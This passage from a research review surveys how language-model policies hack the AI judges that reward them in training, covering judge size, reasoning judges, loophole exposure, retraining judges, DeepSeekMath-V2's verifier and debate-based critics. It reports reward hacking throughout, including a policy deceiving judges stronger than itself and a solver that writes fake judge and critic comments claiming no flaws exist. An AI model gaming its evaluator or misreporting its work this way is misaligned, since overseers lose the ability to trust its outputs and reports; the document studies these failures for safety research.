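| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 1.0 | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |

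Better judges tended to lose less of their ability to reject errors. The rank correlation between depth and AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between depth and the gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Onset was not clearly correlated with either AUC or the gap.

Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance contradict the gap account. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7-billion one had a gap of 1.49 over the larger policy. On the gap account, hacking should have begun no sooner with the 3-billion judge, but it began 2.6 times sooner and went much deeper. In the second, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 1.76 over the smaller policy, and the 3-billion one had a gap of 0.99 over the larger policy. Hacking again began sooner and went deeper with the weaker judge,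 despite its larger gap.

The results favour the judge's ability as the explanation but don't settle the question. The formula for the gap includes AUC, and its other terms are constant for a given policy. With only two policies, the two explanations therefore make similar predictions for most pairings, and their correlations with depth did not clearly differ. The study also used only small models and one kind of task.

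The design also barely tests the case that matters most for AI oversight, in which the policy is far more capable than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems almost as well (58.5% against 61%). Hacking began no sooner with this judge than with one the same size as the policy. The depth of hacking was 0.98 with the smaller judge and 0.97 with the other, both so near the maximum that the comparison left no room for a larger effect. A far more capable policy might find errors in its judge that these policies could not.

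Training against the judges produced little real learning. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points in any pairing. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training often rose much more. Wang checked four pairings where this happened and found that the rise came mostly from random samples becoming more like the policy's single most likely answer. A control used the answer key as the reward, as in Zhou's study. It raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy's lack of progress under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from zero, so its lack of progress may have had another cause.

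### What reasoning adds to a judge

The judges in Wang's study gave an immediate verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with ones that reason first. As in the experiment of Gao and colleagues, the researchers treated a larger model's scores as correct, in this case those of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores for answers to general requests. Some learned to give a score immediately, and others first learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges.

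The two kinds of judge looked similar before policy training. The table shows their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, and then how the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b changed during training.

| Fixed judge used in training | Agreement beforehand | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | eventually fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with written criteria | 89.7 | eventually fell |
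| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | eventually fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | eventually fell |

When policies were trained against judges that scored immediately, the judges' scores climbed almost to the maximum while those from gpt-oss-120b declined. Giving a judge criteria written by gpt-oss-120b improved its agreement but did not stop policies from hacking it. The smaller reasoning judge did better in training than the 14-billion-parameter judge, although its agreement had been slightly lower. More reasoning also helped. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning allowed more severe hacking than one that wrote 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 trained the highest-scoring policies.

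Those high scores came from misleading the judge rather than from better answers. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned a consistent way to make its responses seem better than they were. The deception worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to guard against it, and on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above several leading models of 2025. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

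Reasoning therefore made the judge harder to hack by simple means, but the study does not show that it improved the policy's work. It also made hacking harder to detect. A developer who trained with an immediate-score judge could have caught the hacking by checking a larger judge's scores, which fell. With the reasoning judges, the larger judge's scores rose steadily too, and the researchers found the problem only by reading the outputs. An 8-billion-parameter policy had learned to deceive judges far more capable than itself, so a large capability gap does not guarantee safety.

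*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite about reasoning. Qwen3 judges were trained to compare short stories, then used to train Qwen3 policies to write them. Scores from a 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the true scores. Before policy training, the judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak. Across all eight, its average advantage was 126 Elo points, which by the standard Elo formula means winning about 67% of the time. The policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end of training, 130 points on average against 60.

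The studies likely disagree partly because they trained their reasoning judges differently. Raychev and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct verdict regardless of how the judge reaches it. Liu and colleagues found that judges trained this way also failed, and that only those that had learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning did well.

The choice of model that supplied the true scores may explain the rest. In both studies, the judges that trained the higher-scoring policies worked the same way as that model, which reasoned before answering in one study and answered immediately in the other. A policy could therefore score higher by satisfying preferences that its judge shared with the scoring model, without writing any better. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility. When they asked a different Qwen3 judge to compare stories from policies trained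 by reasoning judges and by immediate-answer judges, it preferred the latter in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained by an immediate-answer judge opened with the same line, so a policy could score highly while writing very repetitively.

### What a larger judge adds

A larger judge usually delays hacking and raises the peak quality the policy reaches beforehand. This happened with the small reward models of Gao and colleagues, the immediate-score judges of Liu and colleagues, and within each of the three model families in Wang's study. In the first two studies, even the largest judges were eventually hacked, giving higher scores as outputs got worse.

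Enlarging a judge can help even when it is already bigger than the policy. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against judges that answered immediately. The policy reached a peak rating of 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion one, and 1719 with a 14-billion one. By the Elo formula, stories from the policy trained with the largest judge would beat those from the one trained with the smallest about 79% of the time. Among judges that reasoned, however, the 14-billion one did slightly worse than the 8-billion one. These ratings share the weakness of the true scores behind them, but they agree with Wang's finding that a judge's ability matters even when it already has a lead.

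Across model families, a judge's size is a poor predictor of how easily it is hacked. In Wang's study, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters grading the same small policy were hacked to depths of 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. The Qwen judge was the hardest to hack even though the policy was also a Qwen model, so choosing a judge from another family did not help here. The judges' differing ability on the task probably mattered more than any blind spots the Qwen judge shared with the policy.

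It is less clear whether larger policies hack a given judge sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their true scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. The reward model also overstated both policies' scores by about the same amount. In Wang's study, the effect of policy size depended on the judge and the threshold for hacking. Raychev and colleagues found the clearest effect. Against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, while the 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. The largest policy also had the highest peak, so a developer who stopped in time would still have gained from using it. With the immediate-answer judge, larger policies simply scored higher.

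Each of these studies compared only two to four policy sizes, all far below the frontier, so they can't show whether a much more capable policy would find a flaw in the judge that the smaller ones missed.

### What a good test score says about a judge in training

Judges are usually chosen for their accuracy on a fixed test, but the most accurate judge often doesn't train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against copies of one reasoning judge saved at different stages of the judge's training. The copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models with higher accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 tended to train worse policies. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training data predicted policy quality much better, so part of the problem is testing judges on the wrong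 prompts.

An accurate judge can also give the policy little to learn from. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed test, but late in training it gave almost the same reward to every answer in a group, so GRPO had almost no differences to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge kept more variation in its rewards and trained the best policy. The researchers looked at only eight groups of answers for each judge and used another model, GPT-4o, to measure the policies' quality, so the result is better read as an example of the problem than as evidence of how common it is.

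*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which flaws a policy will exploit. The judges had the reference answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The six judges measured had a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99% on the policy's ordinary answers, but some of them accepted formulaic responses that contained no solution. The researchers identified 14 kinds of such responses and tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first.

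They reasoned that training can reinforce a response only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Their measure, exposure, multiplies the two rates:

exposure = share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts × answers per training step

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. One pattern appears in 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Another appears in 0.5%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The first earns about 3.1 rewards per step and the second about 1.2, so the policy should learn to exploit the first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

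Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it the one the judge accepted most often. Lyu and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well exposure and the judge's ordinary accuracy separated exploited patterns from the others. The AUC was 0.974 for exposure and 0.379 for accuracy, which is worse than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair, because a judge's overall accuracy is the same for every pattern and so can't distinguish between them. But a figure below 0.5 means that the more accurate judges tended to be the ones whose flaws were exploited. In one comparison on hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model it was made from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

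The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, a wrongly accepted response is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A judge is therefore most vulnerable on problems near the limit of the policy's ability, where developers most need training to work.

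The researchers first fine-tuned the policies to produce the 14 patterns, because the original policy almost never produced them. Three runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which of several available flaws a policy exploits first, but not how often policies discover such flaws on their own. In the studies by Zhou and Wang, hacking needed no such fine-tuning because the hacked answers were ordinary wrong solutions, which policies produce all the time.

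Some judges remain reliable throughout a training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge that estimated the probability that each answer was right, with its estimates adjusted to match how often answers were right. When a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained against this judge for 25,600 answers per run, the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. That average could still hide some wrongly rewarded errors, because the judge also slightly undervalued right answers. But its probabilities stayed close to the truth as the policy's answers changed, which is stronger evidence of reliability than accuracy on a fixed test.

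An audit done before training can also become outdated as the policy changes. Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns in six further runs, and the policy always exploited the one with the higher exposure first. In four of these runs, the judge accepted the other pattern more often, and in three of those four the policy later switched to it. Once the first pattern filled most of each group, responses using it scored close to the group average, so only a response with a better chance of acceptance could gain an advantage. An audit at the start would have underrated the second pattern because it had earned too few rewards to look dangerous.

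## Retraining the judge as the policy improves

When the policy changes, a developer can retrain the judge on the policy's latest outputs. Each output needs a label of right or wrong. The labels can come from human experts or, on some tasks, from an answer key or a program that checks formal proofs. Other methods take the labels from the models' own verdicts, but a judge trained that way may learn to agree with the policy without getting better at finding its errors.

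### How fine-tuned judges age

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges grade models stronger than the ones whose answers they were trained on. The researchers sorted nine open-weight models into two groups. The weaker and generally older group solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the stronger group solved 42–50%.

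The researchers trained three judges on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, both from the same model. GPT-4o supplied example verdicts with explanations, and an answer key showed which verdicts were right. The judges learned by imitating the right verdicts, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred output more likely and a rejected one less likely, or by both methods. To score on a pair, a judge had to pick the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

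The table gives the percentage of pairs that the DPO judges got right on new questions. The "old" judges had learned from the weaker models' answers.

| Judge | Old judge, weaker models' answers | Old judge, stronger models' answers | Old judge after further training, stronger models' answers | Judge retrained from scratch, stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
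| Ministral 8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Across all three training methods, old judges did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the stronger models' answers. Part of this drop occurred because those answers were harder to grade, since the same three models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points before they had any training as judges. The gain from retraining is a better measure of how outdated the old judges were. Judges trained from scratch on the stronger models' answers beat the old judges on those answers by 4.0 to 7.6 points when the training included DPO, but by at most 2.0 points with imitation alone.

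How much a judge ages also depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, old judges lost less than 2 points when grading the stronger models' answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Retrained judges graded older models nearly as well as the original judges did. On the weaker models' maths answers, the retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher.

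Giving an old judge further training would take less compute than training a new one from scratch. But in Singh and colleagues' tests on the stronger models' answers, the judges given further training still scored about 4 points below those trained from scratch, and one of them did not improve at all. These scores do not support the paper's conclusion that further training removes most of the advantage of starting again. The judges given further training also had less training on the new answers, so more of it might have closed some of the gap.

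Some judges did worse on questions that were not in their training data than on new answers to questions that were, by up to 10.2 points. The untrained models scored about the same on both sets, so the new questions were not much harder. A developer who tests a retrained judge on its training questions will therefore overestimate it.

### Retraining a reward model between rounds

The policies in that study never trained against the judges. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied retraining when the policy is also learning to exploit the reward model. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, in place of human raters. Each of four rounds had the same steps:

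1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The stand-in for human raters picks the better one.
3. A much smaller reward model learns from these choices.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model.

Each round therefore added new information about the true scores. The gap between the small model's scores and the true ones narrowed, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every method still left some hacking after the fourth. Keeping the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each time worked best. When the policy continued from the previous round, it could not recover from earlier hacking, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

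Gao and colleagues had predicted a larger benefit. By their formula, splitting a training distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the final true score. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, four rounds would raise the final score from zero to 5.1 at a distance of 7.4. The formula assumes that each new reward model works as well as the first and that the policy continues from where it stopped. Continuing from there worked worst for Wolf and colleagues, but their rounds were long enough for hacking to begin within a single round, so more frequent retraining might have worked better.

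Language-model judges also benefit from retraining. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a fixed judge's error rate rose as the policy improved. Updating the judge along with the policy reduced the error rate and gave the best results on all five benchmarks.

### One model that writes and scores its own answers

If the policy is also the judge, every update changes both. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example verdicts that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. DPO training made its highest-scoring answer more likely and its lowest-scoring one less likely. The researchers repeated this once with the improved model.

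The model became a slightly better judge without new human labels. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The original human data made a much larger difference, since a version without the example verdicts agreed only 65.1% of the time. The average length of the answers more than doubled, and the model improved little in maths. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off.

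*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to improve the judging directly by having the model judge its own verdicts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered prompts and wrote 11 verdicts on each answer. It then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing these verdicts in pairs, and was trained to produce verdicts like the ones it preferred. After four rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 39.4% of the time, adjusted for length, up from 22.9%. Without the meta-judge, the figure was 35.5%.

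After two rounds of retraining, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five. Better answers can't explain the rise, because the answers in this test all came from the original model. When two of the judge's verdicts differed in score, the meta-judge that compared them preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on such preferences teaches the judge to score generously rather than accurately. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last.

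### Separate judges and policies that improve in turn

An answer key can keep a judge accurate while the judge trains alongside a policy. In *RL Tango* (2025), a policy solves maths problems and a separate judge marks each step, and the two models train in turn. The judge has no labels for individual steps, and its reward depends only on the outcome, as *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) explains. It still learned to mark steps. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, a benchmark of maths solutions with labelled errors, the judge did much better than a model with ten times as many parameters. This is good evidence of real improvement because the judge never trained on the benchmark's labels.

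*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that when only the final verdict is rewarded, a critique that reaches the right verdict through faulty reasoning earns the same reward as a sound one. To address this, the paper has the model use the critique to correct the original answer several times, and rewards the critique more when more of the corrected answers are right. The answer key then tests whether the critique is useful as well as whether its verdict is right.

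A developer can also use the judge only for advice. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the policy writes an answer and revises it using a trained judge's comments, but its reward depends on whether the final answer matches the answer key. The policy therefore gains nothing if the judge accepts a wrong answer. The accuracy of its first attempts, made without comments, rose by about 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary training had stopped improving it.

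### DeepSeekMath-V2's proof verifier and the check on its verdicts

Proofs in ordinary language have no final answer to look up. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a policy to write such proofs together with a judge, called a verifier, to grade them. The researchers collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).

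The verifier lists a proof's problems and then gives a score. In the first stage of training, its reward depended on how close this score was to the mathematicians':

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

A verifier could earn the full reward under this rule while inventing the problems it listed. If experts gave a proof 0.5 because of a missing case, a verifier that also gave 0.5 but marked a correct calculation as wrong would get a reward of 1. The mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reports, and the researchers used these grades to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems in a report are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so a report with only invented problems could earn nothing.

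The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the verifier was trained to earn high grades from it, so part of the rise could be judge hacking. The result would be stronger if mathematicians had graded reports from before and after the training.

The policy, which Shao and colleagues call the generator, then trained against the verifier. It had to write a proof and assess that proof in the same format. Without this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. Its reward was:

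reward = 0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × meta-verification grade)

Here the accuracy of the self-assessment is 1 minus the difference between the generator's score for its own proof and the verifier's. The table shows the reward in five cases, assuming the self-assessment gets a full grade from meta-verification.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
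|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The rule encourages the generator to report the flaws that the verifier finds. But if the verifier misses a flaw, the generator gets a higher reward for calling the proof complete than for reporting the flaw. Both models can then end up accepting the same mistake.

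### Using more computation to label harder proofs

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and people needed longer to label its proofs. DeepSeek first gave the human labellers several of the verifier's reports to speed up their work, and then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes many independent reports on each proof.
2. For every report that claims a problem, several meta-verifications check the claim, and the majority decides whether it is valid.
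3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no report contains a valid problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, these labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they give no figure.

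Extra computation helps because a verifier that usually misses a flaw may sometimes find it, and checking a stated flaw is easier than finding one. If each report has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, eight reports have an 83% chance of finding it at least once. Training on the resulting label can teach the verifier to find such flaws more reliably.

More reports from the same verifier can't reveal a flaw it never finds. A proof with only such flaws would get a label of 1, which would train the next verifier to accept similar proofs. DeepSeek also started each generator from the current verifier's weights, and each later verifier from a model that combined the skills of generating and verifying proofs, so generators and verifiers probably share many blind spots.

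The strongest evidence that the system works comes from human graders. Mathematicians marked the final model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90. For each problem, the model first wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks. For the others, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

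These results show that the final verifier was accurate enough to pick out good proofs on a small set of contest problems. Shao and colleagues did not compare retraining the verifier with keeping it fixed, so it is unclear how much the retraining contributed. They also report that their model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but the verifier graded those proofs, and only their model had been trained to score well with it.

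### Grading criteria that change with the policy

A developer can also update a judge by changing its rubric, the list of criteria it grades by. *RARE* (2026) shows why a fixed rubric becomes less useful. As training went on, all eight of the policy's answers to a prompt got full credit on more and more of the original criteria, which left GRPO no differences to learn from on those criteria. To test a revised rubric, the researchers trained two copies of a partly trained policy that wrote video scripts for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with the new. The new rubric led to better final scores for all three kinds of video.

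A revised rubric can also penalise bad behaviour that nobody foresaw. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a policy being trained to write research reports began to include irrelevant Python code, which the original rubric did not mention. After the system compared the policy's recent outputs and added a criterion against the code, the behaviour became less common. The system also bases criteria on documents from searches, so the rubric can include outside information even without human labels.

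Revising the rubric may matter less than having a good one at the start. The system in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) produced policies that scored 9.5 points higher on average than those trained with an ordinary reward model, but only 2.0 points higher than those trained with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1.

The most convincing tests of changing rubrics compare them with known results. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model writes criteria for its own reasoning. During training, meeting these criteria became more strongly correlated with getting the right final answer. The correlation did not change in a version where the model was not trained to write better criteria.

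*JET* (2026) compared a repeatedly revised judge with one that used a fixed rubric, measuring how far each judge's scores were from the true reward for an agent's work. The revised judge's average error was 23–25% lower on partly completed tasks, but the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. Most of the improvement seems to have come from program code that the system wrote for the judge, because the code was about as accurate without a language model.

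Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, used criteria that changed over time to improve the instructions, tools and memory around an AI agent without changing the model itself. The judge checked each criterion without knowing whether the agent had succeeded. The system then prioritized criteria that separated successes from failures, and kept a change to the agent only if it raised results on a separate set of tasks. With one model, average success on new tasks rose from 44.2% to 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method. A misleading criterion could waste effort, but it could not make a harmful change look like an improvement unless the task scores were also wrong.

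Some studies rely on other AI judges instead. *EvoRS* (2026) had three language models grade its final policy's writing, with the method that produced each text hidden, and all three gave that policy the highest overall scores. Hiding the method prevents one kind of bias, but the judges could still share a weakness that the policy had learned to exploit, as some judges in the previous section did.

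### Whether judge and policy can drift together

When a judge and a policy learn only from each other, both can increase their rewards by agreeing more often. For example, if a judge is rewarded for matching the policy's ratings of the policy's own answers, both models get the maximum reward when the policy labels every answer correct and the judge accepts them all. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that updating a policy and its rubric together can create feedback loops and gradually change what the criteria mean.

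Experiments with simpler rewards show how this happens. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned a reward when its answer agreed with its other answers to the same question. It did about as well at first as a model trained with correct answers, but later learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones, which could make its performance collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested a similar reward based on majority votes and found that it helped only models already specialised in maths. One general model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it settled on a single answer. Rewarding models for their own certainty led to collapse in every setting tested.

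Training a model on its own judgments, with no outside check on correctness, can still help when the model's knowledge is better than its usual answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, the rewards are −0.5 and −1.2, and training makes the right answer more common. If the probabilities are reversed, the same training makes the wrong answer more common, and nothing in the reward shows which case applies.

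There is also evidence that better design can delay or prevent collapse without labels. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across different views of the same data and does not let the current policy set its own reward. Training stayed stable, and in several settings the policy was at least as accurate as one trained with true answers, getting up to 94% of a set of school maths problems right. In *J-Zero* (2026), one model writes tasks, another solves them and a third judges the solutions, with no outside data. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, mostly through better results on hard pairs. J-Zero's judge was already very accurate before this training, though, and RM-Bench does not test it on the latest policy's answers, which are the most likely to exploit its weaknesses.

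Other methods reduce the risk by tying part of the training to an outside source. *ARCO* (2026) first trains an AI agent only on whether it completes its tasks, so the judge can learn from the agent's recent work before the judge's scores affect training. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) rewards its rubric writer both for separating the current policy's answers and for agreeing with an existing set of ranked answers. The second reward limits how far the rubric can drift, but it cannot make the rubric more accurate than those rankings, which do not cover mistakes that only a newer policy makes.

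In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can provide new information about whether a proof is correct, even when the proof is too hard for people to grade. Shao and colleagues note that a proof is guaranteed to be correct if it passes the assistant's checks. But someone must first translate the problem into a formal language, and the assistant can't check whether the translation means the same as the original.

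## Training a critic against the policy to help a weaker judge

Retraining a judge requires new labels, which become harder to get as the policy's errors become subtler. Another approach leaves the judge unchanged and trains a critic to help it. The critic argues that the policy's answer is wrong, and the judge reads both the answer and the critique before deciding. The same model serves as policy and critic, so what it learns about a subject can improve both its answers and its critiques. However, the tests on small Qwen2.5 models showed that learning to solve problems doesn't always improve a model's judgement, so training rewards the model for its critiques as well as its answers.

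Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of training in 2018 and called it "debate". They hoped that a judge who can't evaluate an answer directly could still follow an argument about it, and that a false answer would be harder to defend against an equally able opponent.

Most experiments since then have tested whether debate helps a judge but have not trained the debaters. In two 2022 studies, human debaters' arguments did not clearly help people answer questions about a text. Later studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which only one side argues. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in these studies were more accurate with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, though the advantage was smaller when the judge could see all the evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with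 Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train its debaters, and its judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with them than with debaters that had only learned to imitate examples. Training a lone consultant brought no such gain. Two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments helped the judge almost as much as a debate, so most of the benefit may have come from hearing both sides.

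### The game and its rewards

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate prevents judge hacking during training. Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Each game had up to five steps:

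1. The policy, as solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. In some runs, the solver writes a short rebuttal.
4. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides eight times whether the final answer is right.
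5. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. To train a turn, the researchers kept the earlier turns fixed and sampled several versions of it, so they compared each critique with others of the same solution. Rewards from both roles updated the same model.

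The opposed rewards are meant to discourage the solver from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Suppose the solver finds a phrase that wins all eight votes for a wrong answer. Training without a critic would reinforce the phrase. When a critic is trained too, a critique that exposes the error and changes six of the votes earns a reward of 0.75, while other critiques earn nothing, so training makes such critiques more common. The critic can gain more by exposing tricks that work better on the judge.

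In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that a developer would keep only the solver's first answer at deployment and discard the rest of the debate. The critic exists to improve the rewards, and they accept that it may lie as long as the solver's answers become more accurate as a result.

### Accuracy and the judge's stability

The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same policy. In one, the judge graded solutions without a critic, and in the other, the rewards came from the answer key. Except in the answer-key method, they used the true answers only for measurement.

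| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and true ones. More importantly, it kept the judge's Matthews correlation with the truth stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak. Without a critic, the correlation declined steadily, and accuracy fell after its peak even as the solver's reward kept rising. This matters because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and would probably train past that point.

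The evidence for the higher peak is weaker than the reported probability of 99.9% suggests. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four runs with a critic, and had a single run with the answer key.

Slower learning could also explain part of the delay in hacking. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Slower learning can't easily explain a higher peak, though, and the solver's late behaviour also differed between the two conditions.

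Two simpler remedies failed. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it graded them one at a time. Requiring solutions to be written in short numbered steps should have made them easier to check, but it lowered peak accuracy, and the policy eventually hacked the judge more severely.

### What the solver learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

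In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for the letters typed after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon and that any subset of the other seven letters could remain, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. The judge accepted the solution, which also claimed that the critic had found no flaws and that the judge could follow every step, although no critic was taking part.

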